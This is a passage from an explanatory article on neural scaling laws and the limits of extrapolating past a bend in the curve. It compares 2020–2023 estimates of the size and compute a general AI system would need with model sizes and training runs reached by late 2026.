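The formula can describe scores that get worse before they get better, which a single power law can't. On an extrapolation benchmark, it gave the best forecast for 75 per cent of the language tasks, while the next best formula did so for 10 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues later compared it with their own law, and each did better on six of the 12 benchmarks. The formula also predicted some of GPT-3's results from the seven smaller models in its series, a jump from 13 to 175 billion parameters. For many other tasks,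 seven models were too few because results varied too much between random seeds.

But no amount of fitting can predict the bend from data well below it. There, x/d is small and the last bracket is almost exactly 1. If f is 0.1 and c₁ is 1, then even at half the size where the bend occurs, the bend changes y by only about one part in 10,000, which is too little to detect in real test scores. The data look like those from a straight line and contain no usable information about where the line will bend or how steep it will be afterwards.

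Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that learned to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples and averaged over more than 1,000 networks at each setting. The curve bent sharply at around 415 examples, where performance began to improve much faster. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included some networks trained on at least 720 examples, well past the bend. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many networks, they still needed points from at least 415. Averaging over more networks can therefore reduce how far past a sharp bend the data must extend, but it does not make the bend predictable from earlier points alone.

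In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to cases where parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate all change together. They report better extrapolations than earlier formulas, in one example to scales ten times larger in several of these quantities at once. In their formula, the place where a curve bends as one quantity grows can depend on the others. A bend seen at one parameter count might therefore appear at a smaller or larger one with a different amount of data, much as the threshold Du and colleagues found depended on loss rather than model size.

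*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods produce a single best curve, although such extrapolations are inherently uncertain. Forecasters can convey this uncertainty by giving a range instead. But where the data can't reveal a later bend in the curve, the width of the range has to come from an assumption about how often curves bend, and there is little experience with models above a trillion parameters to base that assumption on.

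### From ten billion to ten trillion parameters

Suppose a developer has trained models of up to 10^10 parameters and wants to know what one with 10^13 will do. Someone who believes in smooth progress might hope to predict across this jump, which covers most of the intermediate range. If the models are dense and train on 20 tokens per parameter, compute rises a millionfold, from 1.2 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. In the longest test discussed here, Caballero and colleagues (2022) report that their formula accurately predicted downstream performance at more than 100,000 times the compute used in the fit. They also argue, though, that such a forecast can succeed only if there is no sharp new bend far beyond the data. Most of the other tests cover much shorter distances.

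| Forecast | What it predicted | How much further in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caballero and colleagues | downstream performance | over 100,000 times | reported as accurate |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss on code | at least 10,000 times | very close |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's pass rate on selected coding problems | at least 1,000 times | close, except on the easiest group |
| Patel and colleagues | accuracy later in training | 18 times | about half the error of other methods |
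| Epoch AI | average benchmark scores | 10 times | off by 6 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues | scores on 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times | off by 2.0 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | scores on 66 tasks later in training | up to 5 times | off by 2.0 points on average |

Even predictions of the loss become doubtful over such a distance. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and Epoch AI's later correction of it, which were fitted to essentially the same experiments, both predict 2.13 nats at 10^10 parameters. At 10^13, the original predicts 1.75 and the correction 1.84. On the made-up test with the steep S-curve, that difference could change the predicted score by up to 18 points.

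A small error in a slope similarly distorts a direct forecast of accuracy. Under the rule that ten times the compute halves −log Q, a score of 1 per cent at 10^10 would rise to 93 per cent at 10^13. If each tenfold increase in compute left 70 per cent of −log Q instead of half, the score would rise to only 58 per cent. Mistakes about single tasks affect averages less, but a test on which the small models already do well will probably be close to its maximum by 10^13, so the forecast may be right but of little interest.

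Suppose a 10^10-parameter model gets 80 per cent of the questions on a task wrong, and each tenfold increase in parameters has been cutting errors by a tenth. The straight line predicts 58 per cent wrong at 10^13. If the curve bends sharply at 10^12, and a tenfold increase from there cuts errors by three quarters, the model at 10^13 gets 16 per cent wrong. If progress stops at 10^12 instead, it gets 65 per cent wrong. Models up to 10^10 would give the same results in all three cases. A gentler bend would be only slightly easier to detect. With f and c₁ both equal to 1, a bend at 10^12 changes the error of the 10^10 model by about 1 per cent of its value, which differences between random seeds could easily hide.

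The developer would have to train a model past the bend to find out. In the addition experiment, the fit needed networks trained on about 1.7 times as many examples as at the bend. If parameters behaved similarly, which nobody has shown, a bend at a trillion parameters would require a model of about 1.7 trillion. Going from there to ten trillion is a factor of six in parameters, or about 35 in compute. That is still a longer extrapolation than most of the tests in the table, but a far more sensible one than a factor of a million.

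OpenAI's ratios lead to a similar conclusion. If two models both train on 20 tokens per parameter, the one with a ten-thousandth of the compute has a hundredth of the parameters. A developer would therefore need runs of around 10^11 parameters to forecast the loss of a 10^13-parameter model as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Forecasting its coding performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute would require about 3 × 10^11 parameters, and both sizes are well inside the intermediate range.

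Training one model at 10^11 parameters and one at 10^12 would also add only about 1 per cent to the compute needed for a model at 10^13. The 10^12 run takes a hundredth of that compute, and the 10^11 run takes a ten-thousandth. The developer would get two more chances to notice a bend before training the largest model, though neither run would reveal a bend above 10^12.

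## How large a general system was expected to be

The figure of a hundred trillion parameters began as a rough count of synapses. Between 2020 and 2023, several people tried to estimate more carefully what a general system would require. Some considered a system that would transform the economy, and others considered one that would score very highly on language tests or write text indistinguishable from a person's. Most estimated training compute, which can be converted to a model size only by assuming an amount of training text per parameter.

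### Cotra's comparison with the brain

The most influential estimate comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, means AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress.

Cotra started with the compute needed to run such a system. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second, and she guessed that a network designed with the knowledge of 2020 would need ten times as much, or 10^16. To convert this into a parameter count, she used two ranges. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and a model would have to process about 0.1 to 10 inputs per second to keep pace with a person. She checked the second range against the speed of conversation (about 2.5 words per second), reading speed (about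 4), human reaction times and the rate at which synapses fire.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra expected researchers to favour smaller models, because larger ones need more data, and centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14 parameters, three times the top of the intermediate range.

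Her formula for training compute is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the compute needed to run the model for one second of human-speed thinking, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, which is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a text predictor, H is one token, or about a quarter of a second of reading. For a customer service model, it is at most the length of a phone call and probably much less, since the right reply usually depends on what the customer just said. But natural selection may have shaped some abilities over whole generations, and training a model to have them might require horizons of years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

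Her median estimates therefore run from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to about 10^38 for long ones. She assumed much less data than later practice would suggest. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, her scaling law gave roughly 10^13 examples, whereas 20 tokens per parameter would be 6 × 10^15 tokens. By the 6ND rule, training on that much text would take 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP, which happens to match her short-horizon median.

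Cotra also considered three other biological comparisons. One based the number of parameters on the information in the human genome. The others based training compute on the computation done by one brain in a lifetime of learning, or by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She combined everything into one probability distribution. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, she said that it spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but defends it as a way to rule out extremes, which is probably all that such a wide distribution can do.

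### Extending the benchmark curves

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, started from test scores instead. He sorted the tests that OpenAI had run on the eight GPT-3 models into 11 categories, including translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension, and rescaled the scores so that guessing scored zero and the best achievable result scored one. He then plotted the scores against each model's loss and fitted S-shaped curves. He used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much compute each further reduction in loss would take.

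Finnveden concluded that close to optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough. Measured from GPT-3, that is at least 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and more likely 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29. At 2020 prices, the larger runs would have cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. He thought better software might cut this by about a factor of ten, and better hardware over the following five to ten years by another factor of ten.

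Under the scaling law Finnveden used, model size grows a little faster than the square root of compute, so five or six orders of magnitude more compute implies a model 750 to 2,800 times the size of GPT-3, or roughly 1.3 to 4.9 × 10^14 parameters. This range includes Cotra's median, which Finnveden took as some evidence that her median was about right. It isn't strong evidence, because the two estimates are of different things. His was for a model with near-perfect scores, which he thought could easily take over much customer service, personal assistance and routine research work but probably couldn't automate most of the economy. Cotra's 80 per cent interval for the parameter count, as he reported it, ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18.

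The fit also rests on few data points. The biggest model in the series was only beginning to improve on one of the categories, questions that people had written to fool language models. Finnveden warned that the important predictions would be "quite shaky", since most of the milestones were more than a factor of 100 beyond GPT-3.

### Halving GPT-3's loss

Someone on a forum in 2020 asked, in effect, how far GPT-3 was from predicting text as well as a human. One answer took human performance to be about half of GPT-3's loss and calculated what this would take. It used OpenAI's scaling law for compute,

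L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. (One of these is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73 nats. Halving the loss means raising C until the formula gives about 0.86. Because the exponent is so small, that takes a factor of 2^(1/0.048), which is about 1.9 million, or 2.2 million with the answer's rounding. From GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a 2.2-million-fold increase comes to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. A dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with this compute would have about 76 trillion parameters, near the top of the intermediate range.

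The answer also estimated that if the largest projects kept doubling their compute every 3.4 months, someone would train such a model around 2027, which the writer thought a little unlikely. If developers instead waited for better hardware and algorithms to halve the cost every 16 months, the answer estimated that a training run that would have cost $10 trillion in 2020 would cost $1 billion in 2038.

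The figure of 2.2 million depends heavily on the assumption about human performance. If human loss were 30 per cent below GPT-3's instead of 50 per cent, the same formula would require only about 1,700 times GPT-3's compute, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The formula also sets no lower limit on loss. The later formula of Hoffmann and colleagues sets one at 1.69 nats, and half of GPT-3's loss is well below that, so no amount of compute would be enough. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different text. Either the human level was nearer to GPT-3's than the answer supposed, or the 1.69 limit is too high. In both cases, 7 × 10^29 FLOP is a poor guide to the compute that a general system needs, though it is what the 2020 trend implied.

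An essay from March 2021 considered what people could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times the compute used for GPT-3, or about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. Anyone who believes this would probably be enough for transformative AI should put most of their probability below that figure, whatever they think about brains. That belief makes the longest of Cotra's horizons, with a median near 10^38 FLOP, look too pessimistic. The argument sets an upper limit but doesn't establish how far below it the real requirement lies.

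### The cost of an artificial worker

Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, complained that people use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for at least four different things:

1. a system that gets top marks on tests such as the SAT and can pass for human in conversation
2. a system that can do the work of an above-average employee in many industries, at least in jobs done remotely
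3. AI deployed so widely that it replaces or radically changes the work of a large share of people
4. more extreme possibilities, such as a conscious, malicious or superintelligent system

Barak, a computer scientist, considered the first "more of a parlor trick" and the fourth too speculative for numbers. He therefore estimated the size needed for the second, assuming, though he doubted it, that scale alone would be enough. He guessed 10 to 100 trillion parameters, the last tenfold step of the intermediate range.

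He had several reasons for expecting to need more than the half-trillion parameters of Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of the time. One was reliability. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time does very well on a test, but with a 5 per cent risk of error at each step, it would complete a 20-step conversation without error only 36 per cent of the time. Another was memory. GPT-3 could take in about three pages of text at once, while an employee has to remember what happened last week and last year. In a standard transformer, the compute and memory needed to process a text grow with the square of its length. Scores on BIG-bench, the collection of language tests, were also rising by only about four points for each tenfold increase in size, although PaLM had improved faster.

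Barak then estimated training costs by scaling up from GPT-3, which cost about $5 million. Because training compute grows with the square of model size, he arrived at $50 billion for ten trillion parameters and $5 trillion for a hundred trillion. He thought nobody might ever build a system costing more than $100 billion. Running these models would also be expensive, because a model has to "think" as well as talk, and may need to generate many answers and pick the best. He estimated that simulating one worker would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour with the smaller model and ten times that with the larger, and he considered a system costing $1,000 an hour unlikely to replace people on a large scale.

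So Barak thought generally useful AI was achievable but would require more than larger models. Much of his list of missing ideas concerns memory, multi-step work and choosing among candidate answers, and parameter count doesn't measure any of these.

### Telling a model from a person

The last of these estimates comes from Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) and isn't based on the brain. Their paper, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed what became known as Epoch AI's "direct approach". They assume that if an expert can't distinguish a model's work from a competent person's, the model must be at least as competent. They then ask how much text the expert would need to read to tell the difference.

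Suppose a perfect judge reads a text one token at a time and tallies the evidence that a model wrote it. Each token supplies evidence roughly equal to the model's reducible loss, which is the gap between its loss and the floor. Starting from even odds, the judge needs about 1.8 nats on average to stop at 90 per cent confidence. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats by the Hoffmann formula, so a perfect judge would recognise its writing after about seven tokens. Human judges miss most of the clues, and if this makes them 50 times slower, they need about 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

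To make an estimate for transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu had to guess two quantities. The first was the slowness of human judges, which they put between about 10 and 289 with 70 per cent probability, centred on about 53. The second was the length of text over which a model must pass as human, which they put between 3,129 and 141,714 tokens (from a long article to a book) with the same probability, centred on about 21,000.

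With those middle values, the model's reducible loss would have to fall to about 0.0045 nats. The 2022 formula then gives about 4 × 10^15 parameters and 10^35 FLOP. Small changes in the formula matter a lot this far beyond the models people had trained. Using the constants that Epoch AI published in 2024 gives similar results for those models, but here it gives about 2 × 10^15 parameters and 3 × 10^32 FLOP, some 400 times less compute.

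Barnett and Besiroglu present their estimate as a soft upper bound because a model that is indistinguishable from an expert is competent, but a model can also be competent and still easy to recognise, as Go programs are. They also criticise Cotra's framework because it makes no predictions about intermediate milestones and so can't be tested before general AI arrives. Their own method can in principle be tested on smaller tasks such as chess, and they propose an experiment to measure how slow human judges are, but they had not yet done any such tests.

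### The estimates compared

The table converts the estimates into the same units. Where an estimate included only compute or only model size, the other figure is calculated for a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The exceptions are the estimates by Finnveden and by Barnett and Besiroglu, whose scaling laws determine both figures.

| Estimate | Target | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
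|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | 3 × 10^14 | 10^31 to 10^38, depending on horizon |
| Finnveden, 2020 | near-optimal scores on GPT-3's tests | 1.3 to 4.9 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Forum answer, 2020 | human-level text prediction | 8 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Barak, 2022 | a capable remote worker | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^28 to 10^30 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023 (middle values) | text an expert can't tell from a person's | 4 × 10^15 | 10^35, as an upper bound |

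Barak's estimate and the forum answer's fall within the intermediate range, and the others are above it. If the higher estimates are right, every model in the range falls short of a general system, as the people who wondered about the gap above GPT-3 had assumed. None of the estimates is near a trillion parameters, although Cotra's interval includes that size.

### What trained models have reached

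Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest published estimate for a trained model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for its successor, Grok 4. Developers often keep these figures secret, so newer models may have used more.

The forum answer's 7 × 10^29 FLOP is about 1,400 times the figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI's median projection assumed that the compute of the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a run that size would come about five years after Grok 4, around 2030. Cotra's lowest neural-network median is 14 times higher than the forum answer's figure.

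Performance has moved faster than these ratios suggest. Finnveden (2023) collected his original post with two follow-ups that checked its extrapolations, adding Google's PaLM to the graphs in 2022 and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023. By 2023 he had switched to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. That change alone made the predicted progress faster, because their method gets a lower loss from the same compute. GPT-4's average score was on the trend, although OpenAI had reported results for only four of the more than twenty tests. GPT-4 did better than expected on grade-school science questions, worse on ambiguous pronouns and on reading comprehension with arithmetic, and as expected on everyday common sense.

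All four tests were almost saturated by that point. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 65 times GPT-3's compute. In 2020 Finnveden had thought that near-optimal scores across all the tests would take at least 1,000 times more compute, and that he would "be somewhat surprised" if 100 times were enough. Four tests are too few to show that he was wrong, because a model that nearly saturates the easier tests may still score poorly on the rest. From his updated graphs, he thought that reaching 90 per cent of the maximum score would take about 10 times more compute and reaching 95 per cent about 1,000 times more, a hundredfold difference for the last five points.

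The clearest comparison of Cotra's forecast with events is *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It credits her with foreseeing the enormous spending on data centres and with choosing a measure of progress that has held up. But her central date for AGI was in the 2050s, while the post describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The post also uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks ranked by how long they take people. By early 2026, systems could do most tasks that take seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and were approaching those that take a full day.

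Astral Codex Ten rules out the shortest of Cotra's horizons because AI can now handle tasks lasting seconds but has not transformed the economy. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's is the length of task that a finished system can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. A model that trains mainly on single tokens might still learn to do a day's work. Even so, part of the short-horizon forecast was wrong. It predicted that a model as capable as people at brief tasks would require around 10^31 FLOP and would transform the economy. Systems good at brief tasks arrived with far less compute and have had a smaller effect.

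### Better algorithms

Much of the gap between the forecasts and the results comes from improvements in algorithms. A forecast of how much compute a system needs "with 2020 methods" can be correct but misleading in 2026, because developers now use newer methods.

Cotra knew this and included a forecast of algorithmic progress, but wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of her model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can directly optimise a narrow benchmark but not a system that doesn't exist yet. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

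The blog takes its figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update of it put algorithmic improvement at about 30 per cent a year. The actual figure was about 200 per cent, so each year developers needed only a third as much compute as the year before for the same result. Physical compute for the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year. Together, these increased "effective compute" 10.7-fold a year, when the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold.

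A threefold annual improvement compounds to a factor of about 730 over six years. Dividing the forum answer's 7 × 10^29 FLOP by that factor gives about 10^27, only twice the estimate for Grok 4. The same division lowers Finnveden's range for near-optimal scores to between 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which falls between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and Cotra's short-horizon median to about 1.4 × 10^28. Put another way, if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it rises 2.2-million-fold in a little over six years, or by the second half of 2026 counting from GPT-3.

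The agreement is striking but partly luck. The 2.2 million figure came from a doubtful guess about human prediction, and a year of algorithmic progress helps some tasks more than others. Nobody has shown that today's models have half of GPT-3's loss on the same text, and they can't have if the lowest achievable loss is as high as Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. The calculation does show that raw compute and parameter counts badly understate how far the field has moved along the curves people drew in 2020.

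If Cotra's figure of 3 × 10^14 parameters were right for 2020 methods, later methods would need fewer. No one can say exactly how many fewer, because better algorithms save compute in ways that don't correspond directly to a reduction in parameters. A general system could then turn out to be a model from the middle of the intermediate range, and studying that range would mean studying general systems as well as their predecessors.

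### Training to reason, and the gap between prediction and work

Another change was harder to predict from the loss curves. Astral Codex Ten identifies a bend in the trend of METR's task lengths around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering a question. DeepSeek's r1, which Carlini described as learning from its own successful attempts at hard problems, is part of the same change. The forum answer and Finnveden's curves did not account for it because they treated ability as a function of how well a model predicts text. After this further training, a model can be much better at mathematics or programming without predicting ordinary web pages any better.

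Barak came closest to anticipating that chains of reasoning and a way of choosing among many attempts would get more from a model of a given size. He expected a working system to need both, but he saw them mainly as drawbacks.

People had already questioned whether a model that predicts text as well as a human could also work as well as one. One reply to the 2020 forum answer pointed out that a model can beat people at next-word prediction through superhuman memory, or by analysing an author's vocabulary. Such a model might pass the 7 × 10^29 milestone and be no closer to doing a job. Conversely, a programmer who can't predict the next word of a novel can still fix a bug. Human-level loss is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for useful work, so estimates based on it could be too high or too low.

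A language researcher made a related objection to Finnveden's post, arguing that a model can write a convincing news article without being able to do any of the work that comes before it, such as deciding what is newsworthy, persuading sources to talk and judging whom to believe. The researcher also thought that high scores often reveal the limits of a test. When annotators disagree about the right answer, a model can match the average human score and still perform at a level that an employer might not accept from a person. Finnveden replied that a system can matter without beating people at everything, and that many services people rely on, such as machine translation, fail more than 1 per cent of the time. He agreed that nobody would automate a whole job just by giving a language model a description and ten examples.

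Six years later, AI systems do the tasks that Finnveden thought would be easy to automate, such as routine programming. But the researcher's point about unexpected situations helps explain why good scores on brief tasks have not led to the transformation that Cotra's short-horizon forecast described.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected more fundamentally to Cotra's method because he expected some new approach to make her calculations irrelevant, much as nobody in 1900 could have built an aeroplane by improving existing machines. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such break had occurred by early 2026, and that reasoning at the time of answering was too small a change to count as one. On this account, progress in effective compute has been smooth since 2020, and Cotra's main mistake was misjudging its speed. That mistake still put her central forecast some twenty years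 too late.

### Whether any present system is general

People disagree about how large a general system is, partly because they disagree about whether one already exists. Barak's four definitions explain much of the dispute.

The case for calling present models general rests on their breadth. In 2020 Finnveden wrote that a single model reaching human level on almost all of the tests, with at most a hundred examples of each, would be "substantially more impressive" than a system trained specially to do so on one, which would not impress him. Present models answer questions in law and chemistry, translate, write programs and hold conversations without separate training for each. They can reasonably be called general by Barak's first definition, which is close to the one that the forecasting site Metaculus used at the time. The language researcher already argued in 2020 that a lot of fairly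 transformative AI had arrived, and that companies just hadn't finished putting it to use.

The argument that AGI does not exist yet rests on whether AI can do whole jobs. Astral Codex Ten treats AGI as not yet invented, and cites a guess by the AI Futures team's forecasters that AI would have to manage tasks of several weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Barak rejected exam scores as a definition of AGI before any model had met that standard. He noted that early AI researchers wrongly assumed a program able to beat the world chess champion would have to be generally intelligent, and a high exam score might be no more meaningful.

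The size estimates should be judged by the stricter definitions, because Cotra and Barak were estimating the size of systems that would meet them. No present system has had an impact like that of the industrial revolution. The claim that one could do the job of an above-average remote worker in many industries is much closer to being arguable than it was in 2022. If it is true, Barak's estimate of 10 to 100 trillion parameters was probably too high. By the looser definition, the forecasts aimed at human-level test scores were also too high. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute estimated for Grok 4 would suit a dense model of about two trillion parameters, less than a hundredth of Cotra's median.

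## How large models have become

The figure of two trillion parameters for Grok 4 is only the size that would suit its estimated compute, and developers often choose a different size. OpenAI published the parameter counts of GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 but not GPT-4, and most companies that sell access to their leading models now keep the number secret. The sizes of these closed models are therefore mostly rough estimates. The sizes of open-weight models are known exactly, because anyone can download the parameters and count them.

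### Growth up to GPT-4, then a reversal

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, a 1,500-fold increase in two years. Google's PaLM reached 540 billion in 2022. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) uses a figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but gives no source, so the figure is best treated as an assumption.

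Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, calculated that if the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, the largest models of December 2024 would have been about four times the size of GPT-4, or nearly ten trillion parameters. He concluded that the leading models had instead shrunk to about a tenth of GPT-4's size.

Some of his evidence came from open models. According to an index that combines many benchmarks, the best ones at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense models smaller than GPT-3, yet both did better overall than the original GPT-4.

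Erdil estimated the size of closed models from their speed and price. To produce a token, chips read parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them, so a larger model is slower, more expensive to run, or both. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second for each user, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150.

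Erdil compared these figures with an Epoch AI model of the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour. A model about an eighth of GPT-4's size seemed to fit GPT-4o, which gives roughly 200 billion parameters. He thought this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15 per million tokens. A very efficient company might just have broken even running the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic presumably charged well above cost, so Erdil guessed that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4, with 400 billion parameters.

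These estimates depend on assumptions about profit margins and hardware, and any error in the GPT-4 figure also affects the estimate for GPT-4o. The decrease in size is more certain than the sizes themselves, because OpenAI would have struggled to run a larger model several times faster for a sixth of the price.

### Why developers made models smaller

In Erdil's account, the main cause was that AI products became popular. From 2023, developers had to consider the cost of both training a model and running it for a huge number of users.

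According to Epoch AI's corrected version of the loss formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla (35 billion parameters instead of 70 billion) would reach the same loss if it trained on about 2.6 times as much text. Training would take about 30 per cent more compute, but each token processed afterwards would take half as much. The smaller model would therefore use less compute overall once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. Meta did something similar between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, increasing the training text while keeping the size the same.

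Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably also learned from larger models through distillation. Part of the shrinkage was a correction, as developers switched from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues.

Newer methods also favoured smaller models. A model that writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token the user sees has to write quickly, which is easier for a small model. Developers were also starting to use compute to generate better training text, so they could increase the total compute used to develop a model without adding parameters.

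Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, because the correction to the scaling laws could happen only once and better chips would make larger models affordable. He put an 80 per cent chance on most next-generation models having more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 per cent chance on sizes growing less than tenfold in the three years after that.

Erdil also considered a model with 100 trillion parameters, the top of the intermediate range. The hardware of 2024 could probably have run it at 10 to 20 tokens a second for about $3,000 per million output tokens, which is close to the cost of hiring a person for the same task. He guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, would be a better buy for most customers, though he called this speculation.

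### Open models pass a trillion

Open models soon started growing again. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives its size as 1.04 trillion total parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model with a similar design, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active. Kimi K2 therefore has over 50% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but slightly fewer active ones.

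The team chose this design after small experiments in which adding experts while holding the active parameters fixed consistently lowered the loss. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model that used one expert in 48 needed about 40 per cent less compute than one that used one in eight. K2 has the same one-in-48 ratio, using 8 of its 384 experts at a time. By the 6ND rule, training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of what a dense trillion-parameter model would need at 20 tokens per parameter.

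Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. About 104 billion are active for each token, although Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives only the number of experts in use, 16 of 896. K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer for each token than GPT-3 does. Moonshot says its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months.

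Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was no bigger than K3. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an agency report from October 2026, describes it as a three-trillion-parameter model, but the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion. The company had upgraded K3 by using much more compute in the later stages of training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company released the parameters in early November.

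Other companies have stayed closer to a trillion parameters. The French company Mistral published a model of that size in October 2026, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, with 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active parameters (ABC Money, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, 2026). No open model larger than K3 seems to have appeared by that date.

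Ergo also shows how quickly rules of thumb for guessing a model's size from its speed and price go out of date. On Amazon's ordinary cloud service, it produces about 400 tokens a second for $3 per million output tokens. It is roughly three times as fast as GPT-4o was in 2024 and costs less than a third as much, yet by Erdil's estimate it has more than five times the parameters. Someone using 2024 standards would have guessed that it was tiny. Its small number of active parameters probably explains much of its speed and low price, along with newer hardware and perhaps a lower profit margin.

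Ganguli and colleagues complained that scientists outside industry had no large models to study. This problem has been partly solved. K3 is 140 times larger than the biggest model that was free to download when they wrote, so a university group can now get a model from the middle of the intermediate range. The group may not be able to afford to experiment on it, however, because K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, and Moonshot recommends running it on a system with at least 64 AI chips.

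### Estimating a closed model's size from what it remembers

The size of a closed model has to be estimated indirectly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) proposes a method based on the facts a model can recall, which doesn't depend on prices or hardware. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but its parameters have to store the year an obscure college opened, so the number of such facts it can recall sets a lower limit on its size. Picking one year out of about 500 takes 9 bits of information, and earlier research suggests that a parameter holds between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge. A model that knew a billion such dates would therefore need at least 2 to 4.5 billion parameters to store them.

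Nobody can count every fact a model has learned, so Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, used a sample of 1,400 questions. The easiest are about things like the capital of Portugal. Harder ones are about when a little-known institution was founded, or what a particular computer scientist works on, where the answer must name a paper or colleague as proof. He sorted the questions into seven tiers by testing them on six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model can answer it but the second can't.

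Li then tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line relating their scores to the logarithm of their size:

A = α log₁₀(N) + β

Here A is the score and N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li finds its score on the line and reads off N. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 86 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of three.

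For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, explaining 67 per cent of the variation compared with 41 per cent for active parameters. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. The method therefore estimates a model's total size but not how many of its parameters are active.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

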